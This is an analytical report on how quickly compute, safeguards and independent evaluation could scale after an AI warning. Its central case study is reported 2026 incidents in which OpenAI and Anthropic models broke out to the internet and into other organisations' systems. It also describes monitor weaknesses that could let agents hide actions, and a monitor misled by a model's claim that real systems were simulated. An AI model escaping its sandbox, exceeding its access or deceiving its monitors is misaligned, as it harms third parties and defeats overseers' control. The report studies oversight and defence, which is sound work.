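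The five-year delay is longer than the rule seems to imply. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little less than two tenfold steps, which would add about two years if each step added one. Epoch gets a longer delay by letting the waits accumulate from one step to the next. It also acknowledged that the effect could be about half as strong and that a determined government might shorten the waits.

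So far the growth has not slowed. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier 2026), another Epoch analysis, finds that the record computing capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3 times a year. Part of that growth comes from better chips. If chips deliver 30 per cent more computing capacity for the same money each year, spending on the record site still grew about 2.5 times a year, a little faster than Epoch's starting rate for OpenAI.

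This is only a partial test. Epoch's argument concerned a company's total compute, and a company can build a record site by concentrating its chips in one place. More importantly, companies planned the sites that opened in 2026 one to three years earlier, when turbines and memory were easier to get. If today's queues slow the growth of compute, the effect should appear around 2028 or later. Epoch was right that waits for large projects would lengthen, though much of the lengthening for turbines and transformers comes from many customers ordering at once.

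### Proposals for an "AI Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A year later the White House launched the Genesis Mission, which joins the national laboratories' computers and data into a platform for scientific research. The executive order for the mission compares it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission does not pool AI companies' chips.

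Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an Epoch analysis, estimated what a real national project could do. They assumed that the government would combine the private sector's chips and spend at the peak rate of the Apollo programme, 0.8 per cent of national income, or about $244 billion a year. They calculated the largest training run from the money:

computing = share spent on hardware × three years' spending, adjusted for better chips × operations per dollar × running time × utilization × 2

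The first method gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. It assumes that 80 per cent of spending goes on hardware, chips improve 30 per cent a year, the run lasts 100 days, and chips reach 40 per cent of their theoretical maximum. It also includes a factor of 2 for using less precise arithmetic, which is faster. A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gives the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. The final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4 and some two years ahead of the existing trend. Pooling existing chips would supply a good part of the gain, because it would give the largest project four to five times as much compute.

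Their count of chips now looks too low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that chip companies had delivered the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by late 2025. If the total doubled every seven months, like the record site, it would have passed 27 million by the middle of 2026. Some of those chips are outside the United States, but even if a third of them were, the American total would have passed 27 million by the autumn.

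Berg and Ho's estimate for electricity also looks too low. They thought the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, which it could get from gas plants already planned for 2027 or by taking power from nearby plants, so they did not expect power to hold it back. But Epoch later estimated that computing hardware costs about $30 billion per gigawatt. Berg and Ho expected American spending on hardware of about $230 billion a year, and at Epoch's figure, three years of that would need roughly 23 gigawatts. Part of the gap may come from their assumption about utilization, because a chip running at 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum performance can still draw most of its full power. They also expected the government to get turbines by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. Large turbines are sold out for years, so that would mean taking them from other customers.

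The larger problem is that no such project has started. Berg and Ho looked ahead two and a half years from July 2025. A project approved in December 2026 would have about a year left before their deadline, roughly what the fastest gigawatt site takes to build. It could still pool existing chips, but almost nothing it ordered new would arrive in time. Berg and Ho also warned that very large training runs need smaller trial runs first, which take time that more money cannot eliminate, as Los Alamos found with plutonium.

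### How well the wartime analogy fits

Supporters of a national programme often cite the mobilization of the 1940s. *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, a Hamiltonian Journal essay by the founder of a student foreign-policy chapter, proposes a National AGI Consortium modelled partly on the War Production Board. Companies would hold most of the seats. The consortium would speed up permits and grid connections and pay for research that no single firm would fund, such as ways to test AI systems. Congress would have to renew it every five years.

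This case is strongest on the decision stage. The government can change rules on permits and grid studies in weeks, as Congress did with bidding rules in 1940. It can also take on risk for manufacturers, as it did with pool orders for machine tools. Makers of turbines or memory may be holding back now because they fear a glut. But the essay is wrong to credit the War Production Board with the output, since builders had started most of the plants before the board existed.

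The first objection is that the AI supply chain has almost none of the idle capacity that the United States had in 1940. Micron, the main American memory maker, has already committed more than 75 per cent of its planned output for its 2027 financial year, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* (2026), and some of its contracts run to 2031. Berg and Ho's Defense Production Act orders would only change which customers are supplied first, as wartime priority ratings did.

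Another difference is that the United States now depends on foreign suppliers for advanced chips. In the Second World War, American factories made most of what American forces used, and nobody could bomb them. Today most of TSMC's new plants are in Taiwan, and the leading memory makers include two South Korean companies. A crisis over Taiwan could make a government want more compute and also cut off the supply of chips. Japan cut off the rubber supply in 1942, but the United States had a stockpile and a known chemical process for making synthetic rubber. Advanced chips are much harder to replace, and they lose value too quickly for anyone to store them for years.

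Government money also did more in 1940 than it could now, because it paid for plants that private investors thought too risky. Today investors are already spending heavily. The consultancy McKinsey forecasts nearly $7 trillion of investment in data centres worldwide by 2030, an average of well over $1 trillion a year. Berg and Ho's $244 billion would be a large addition, but most of it would be spent bidding for the same turbines and memory.

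A programme that began after an AI warning would therefore look more like those of 1942 than those of 1940. It would have strong powers and plenty of money, but everything it needed would already have a buyer. The private spending would still help, because like the British and French aircraft orders it has paid for capacity before the emergency, and a government could claim some of that capacity as it opened.

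### A 24-month wait while AI improves

An AI system two years after a warning could be very different from the one that caused it, whereas a shell that protected a ship in 1942 still protected it in 1944. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a wait of *L* months. With a doubling every four months, a 24-month wait allows six doublings, which makes the horizon 64 times as long.

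| Wait | Growth if tasks double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 48 months | 4,096 times | 116 times |

The four-month figure comes from *When AI builds itself* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure, 4.2 months, using the stricter test of tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 89 days for the period since 2024, while its longer record from 2019 gave about seven months.

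If the system behind the warning could do tasks that take a person 16 hours, then after 24 months at the faster rate, systems could do tasks that take 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. At the slower rate, they could do tasks that take about 170 hours, or a little over a month.

Both figures are uncertain. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is hardest to check at the level it has now reached. A system that completes half of the tasks is also far from dependable, and one that can do tasks 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. If Epoch is right that compute will grow more slowly, AI progress should slow too, which makes the 48-month row the least believable. Governments might also slow progress after a warning by limiting training.

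If the computing needed to test a system grows in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do, an order sized for the system that caused the warning would cover about a tenth of the need two years later at the slower rate, and less than a fiftieth at the faster one. The wartime Army also kept changing its requirements, but its commanders knew roughly what a shell could do. If existing chips were moved from other work within a month, the system to be tested would handle tasks only 10 to 20 per cent longer than the one that caused the warning.

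## Staff and safeguards after an AI warning

Moving existing chips within a month would help only if people were ready to run the tests and safeguards were ready to contain the models. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models in training or testing had reached the internet or broken into other organizations' computers without permission. Both companies treated this as a warning, and the dates of their responses suggest roughly which safeguards a company can put in place within weeks.

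Conditions favoured a quick response because each company owned the models, employed the staff and could give orders without a new law or a rival's agreement. Most of the dates also come from the companies themselves, which wanted to look both careful and quick.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did, by date

| Date in 2026 | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic | Begins moving staff to security work, including about 150 product engineers |
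| July | OpenAI | Stops its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in research clusters |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Reports its first three incidents |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Adds monitoring for Astra, a new model that it thinks may be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reports a two-week pause in some training, with its largest run still on hold |
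| 28 August | OpenAI | Restarts the largest run |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Reports that most of the work it had paused has restarted |
| 12 September | Both | Pledge to give outside evaluators access like an employee's |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Pauses training again after another incident |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes training |
| 15 October | Anthropic | Announces that an outside team has begun work |
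| 16 November | OpenAI | Announces agreements with four outside groups |

Stopping work was the quickest step because it needed no new equipment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company imposed its first restrictions immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then reviewed the paused jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

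OpenAI extended its monitoring within weeks. It already monitored its coding agents and its largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, but not every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. Fortune (2026) describes this pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own account the safety, security and research teams carry it out. The system therefore needs enough people on call who can judge an alert at any hour.

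The monitoring also takes about 20 per cent as much computing capacity as the monitored models use. A company with 10,000 chips running such models would need about 2,000 more to monitor them. It could take these from other work if it accepted the delay.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar month of work. The company paused its cyber tests of unreleased models and built a tool that blocks a model's attempt to escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest internal tests into more strongly isolated computers and set rules for the outside firms that run such tests. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

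Neither company had finished when it restarted. On 18 August, a significant number of OpenAI's Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new, more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. At the end of August, Anthropic was keeping some high-risk training tasks paused until people could check them by hand.

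### The second pause

About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, it again stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, compared with about six weeks for the largest run after the July attack. The second pause was shorter, probably because much of the monitoring and isolation already existed, although the September incident was also smaller.

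Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from closed test environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and said it had found no easy route to the internet that agents could use while hiding from its monitors. The new isolation therefore still had serious faults weeks after the company began installing it. New safeguards, like new factories, need time to ramp up while people find the faults that appear only in use.

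Outsiders had not confirmed all the repairs when training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a pilot review that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two groups said they had not verified this.

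### Anthropic's early start

Anthropic began its largest reassignment of staff more than three months before it reported its first incidents. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training new models, and stopped developing most new product features. Each team had to meet targets before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

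These teams cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and set the computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The work took two to three months. If Anthropic had started on 30 July and worked at the same pace, it would have finished around October. The early start helped in the same way as Winchester's educational order.

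The effort helped only in the areas it covered. Anthropic says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and the July incidents came from an outside firm's test systems. Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it had only checked a sample of the records afterwards.

Anthropic had also frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month in April. New tasks were arriving faster than staff could check them, and a person had to judge each one that the automatic checks flagged. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults and used them again only after repairing them. But reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in training.

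### Outside evaluators and what they can see

Until 2026, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release. These tests could miss trouble during training, when some of the worst incidents began. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside a company with the same access as its employees. Apollo tests whether models secretly work against their developers and would be hired for this work, so it has an interest in the answer. But its argument fits the July incidents, which happened during testing rather than public use.

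Anthropic found a first partner, the consultancy Accenture, six days after its September pledge. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic added that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

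The first team with employee-like access came from METR, 33 days after the pledge. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction. Other partners were at an earlier stage, with less access.

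OpenAI took 65 days. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR and two other research groups, Transluce and Goodfire, as its assessors. Their tasks are narrower than an employee's:

- Apollo will study whether models try to undermine their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run and test its monitors.
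- Transluce will review the company's own tests of how models behave.
- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. If they started on the day of the announcement, they will finish in mid-March 2027, six months after the pledge and eight months after the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment.

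Critics say that this is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial talk with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but thinks the pilot falls short of the pledge, which was a fair description by late November.

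Much of the delay came from negotiating terms. Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted a large say in what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Six evaluators need little more than desks, computers and permission, so companies could have settled most of these terms before any incident. A company that agrees to access during a crisis can also narrow it later.

### Security and audits that take longer

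Protecting a model from theft by a powerful state takes much longer than adding a monitor. RAND's 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five levels of security and concluded that companies would need to invest considerably more over several years to hold off the most capable attackers. In April, Anthropic took some of the easier steps, such as reducing access. Harder steps probably mean changing hardware, buildings and the way staff work, which no company can do during a two-week pause. The models will also keep improving while the work goes on.

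Legal duties also take time. Illinois will require audits of AI developers starting in 2028, at least 17 months after the Hugging Face attack. Until then, the public depends largely on promises such as the voluntary White House accord on outside evaluators or auditors, which the companies signed in September 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when deciding what to build. A legal duty could protect evaluators' access after public attention fades, although an audit that checks only paperwork would add little.

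### The supply of evaluators

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of people who work on AI safety. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people are trying to build AI with general human abilities and fewer than 200 work specifically on safety. The safety figure is probably too low under any broad definition, because Anthropic alone moved 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It may be closer to the number of researchers who can test whether a model is deceiving its developers.

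Even a modest programme would use many of these people. If five companies each hosted four teams of six, they would need 120 evaluators. Government testers, independent groups and the companies' own safety teams would all recruit from the same group.

Training more people takes time because, as in the Army's flying schools, the teachers must come from the people already doing the work. If the film's figure is right and each of 200 researchers trains one newcomer a year, who can then train others, the field would need a little over three years to reach 2,000. Newcomers with experience in software security or statistics would learn faster, and a company can move such people in days, as Anthropic did. But judging whether an unfamiliar behaviour matters may depend on having studied many models.

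Outside groups cannot simply borrow company staff, because evaluators need to be independent. OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. That requirement would be a problem for Accenture, which has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. Strict independence rules make the findings more credible but leave fewer people to hire.

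Money was easier to find. METR reported on 14 August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. Most of that period came before the July incidents, so METR was already expanding when companies asked for more of its time. But new funds do not immediately produce experienced staff.

Companies can also lose people during a crisis. OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. He later said that the company was quietly retreating from its pledge. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, Korbak's replacement would have to learn which systems the investigators needed and whom to ask about them.

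### Using AI to replace scarce staff

AI may shorten this wait by doing part of the safety work. Anthropic's search for further incidents is the clearest test of this in the companies' responses. It first used AI agents to search about 141,000 records of cyber tests, which turned up three incidents, and later widened the search to about 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of these, fewer than 2 per cent, for Claude to review.

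People could not have done this in time. At one minute per record, 9.2 million records would take about 153,000 hours, or 77 people working for a year. The runs behind the known incidents had each lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a minute per record would often have been too little.

But the first AI search had missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's staff noticed the gap in August while collecting material for an outside investigation by METR.

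AI monitors can also share a model's errors. When Anthropic tested its new monitors against the earlier incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that the outside systems were only a simulation. A company that replaced all its human reviewers with AI could therefore miss the most serious cases.

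Searching and testing divide easily among thousands of copies of a model, so AI can probably shorten them a lot. Knowing what to look for is harder. Anthropic's tests before release had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. The company says building tests that predict how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, but it also sells such models, and its experience in September shows that AI testers can find faults faster than they can confirm that none remain.

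### Whether a crisis speeds everything up

Some people think institutions move slowly only until they are frightened, so a serious AI warning would clear most delays. Others think a crisis mainly speeds up measures that people have already prepared. The responses of 2026 support the first view for some measures and the second for others.

| Measure | Groundwork before the July attack | Time taken | State at the latest report |
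|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing risky work | Little needed | Immediate | Both companies had resumed most of it |
| Wider monitoring at OpenAI | Monitors for coding agents and large training runs | About a month | In use |
| Stronger isolation at OpenAI | Weaker isolation already in use | More than a month | Many faults fixed, but outsiders had not checked all repairs |
| METR's team at Anthropic | A year of reviewing Anthropic's risk reports | 33 days from the pledge | At work |
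| Four outside groups at OpenAI | Earlier tests with METR and Apollo | 65 days from the pledge | Narrower access than OpenAI pledged |
| Common standards for outside evaluators | Proposals only | Not finished | OpenAI said in November that none existed |

The first view explains the pauses well. OpenAI gave up weeks of work on valuable models and accepted a monitoring system that uses a fifth as much computing as the models it watches. A year earlier, its managers might well have refused to do either. Fear also sped up the decision to let outsiders in, since both companies made their pledges on the same day.

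The other view better explains what happened after the decision. Anthropic already knew METR's staff and methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR had reviewed several of its risk reports over the past year. On 28 July, two days before Anthropic reported its own incidents, METR had published an outline of how outsiders could investigate such incidents. Anthropic then agreed to let METR investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

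But OpenAI had also worked with METR and Apollo, and it still took almost twice as long to offer less. Past work does not guarantee quick access, and some of the difference probably came from how much each company was willing to show. Four months is also too short to prove that measures not prepared in advance cannot be adopted quickly. The companies might have agreed on common standards by now if a government had required them to.

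On this evidence, an alarmed company can stop work at once and strengthen its own systems within weeks. Giving independent experts access takes longer, and meeting the highest security standards takes much longer. Reaching an agreement among rivals is harder still. In August Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down, and said this would need governments as well as companies.

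### What could correspond to educational orders

The closest equivalent to an educational order would be for an AI company to practise, on a small scale and with real models and staff, how it would respond to a warning.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that came close to this. Each participating company shared its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, the companies approved what METR could disclose, and METR then published its findings. It designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company was releasing a model. By the time the summer's incidents made these questions urgent, both sides had learned which records to collect and what they would argue about.

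A company could also rehearse a pause. After the July attack OpenAI had to examine its workloads one by one. It could now keep a list of what each job can reach, who may stop it and which controls it needs before it resumes. Then it could stop a group of jobs without notice, perhaps at night, and time how long the staff take to restart them safely. OpenAI would lose some training time, but it would learn whether the 30-minute rule works when the people it needs are asleep.

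Negotiations held up outside evaluators, and standby contracts would settle the terms in advance. The company and the evaluators would agree on access, private interviews, redactions and a deadline for publishing, and the contract would take effect after a defined event. METR proposed some of these terms in October, including private interviews and openness about what evaluators could not see. The contract could also reserve chips for testing and monitoring. The hardest part would be defining the event, because a company that doubts the warning could delay everything by arguing that the event had not happened. Letting an outside body decide, or using a simple test such as unauthorized access to another organization's systems, would leave less room for that argument.

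Evaluators also need to be cleared before a warning comes. A standby list could name people who have already disclosed their conflicts of interest, passed background checks and learned a company's systems. They would also need good security, because they would hold sensitive information. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Employers would have to agree to release the people on the list, since several companies might want the same evaluators in the same week.

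None of this preparation would cost much compared with a large training run, but it could easily cover the wrong risks. Anthropic spent the spring strengthening its own systems, and then its incidents happened in a contractor's systems. Drills would be more useful if they included contractors and if outsiders chose some of the scenarios, because a company is likely to rehearse the failures it already expects.
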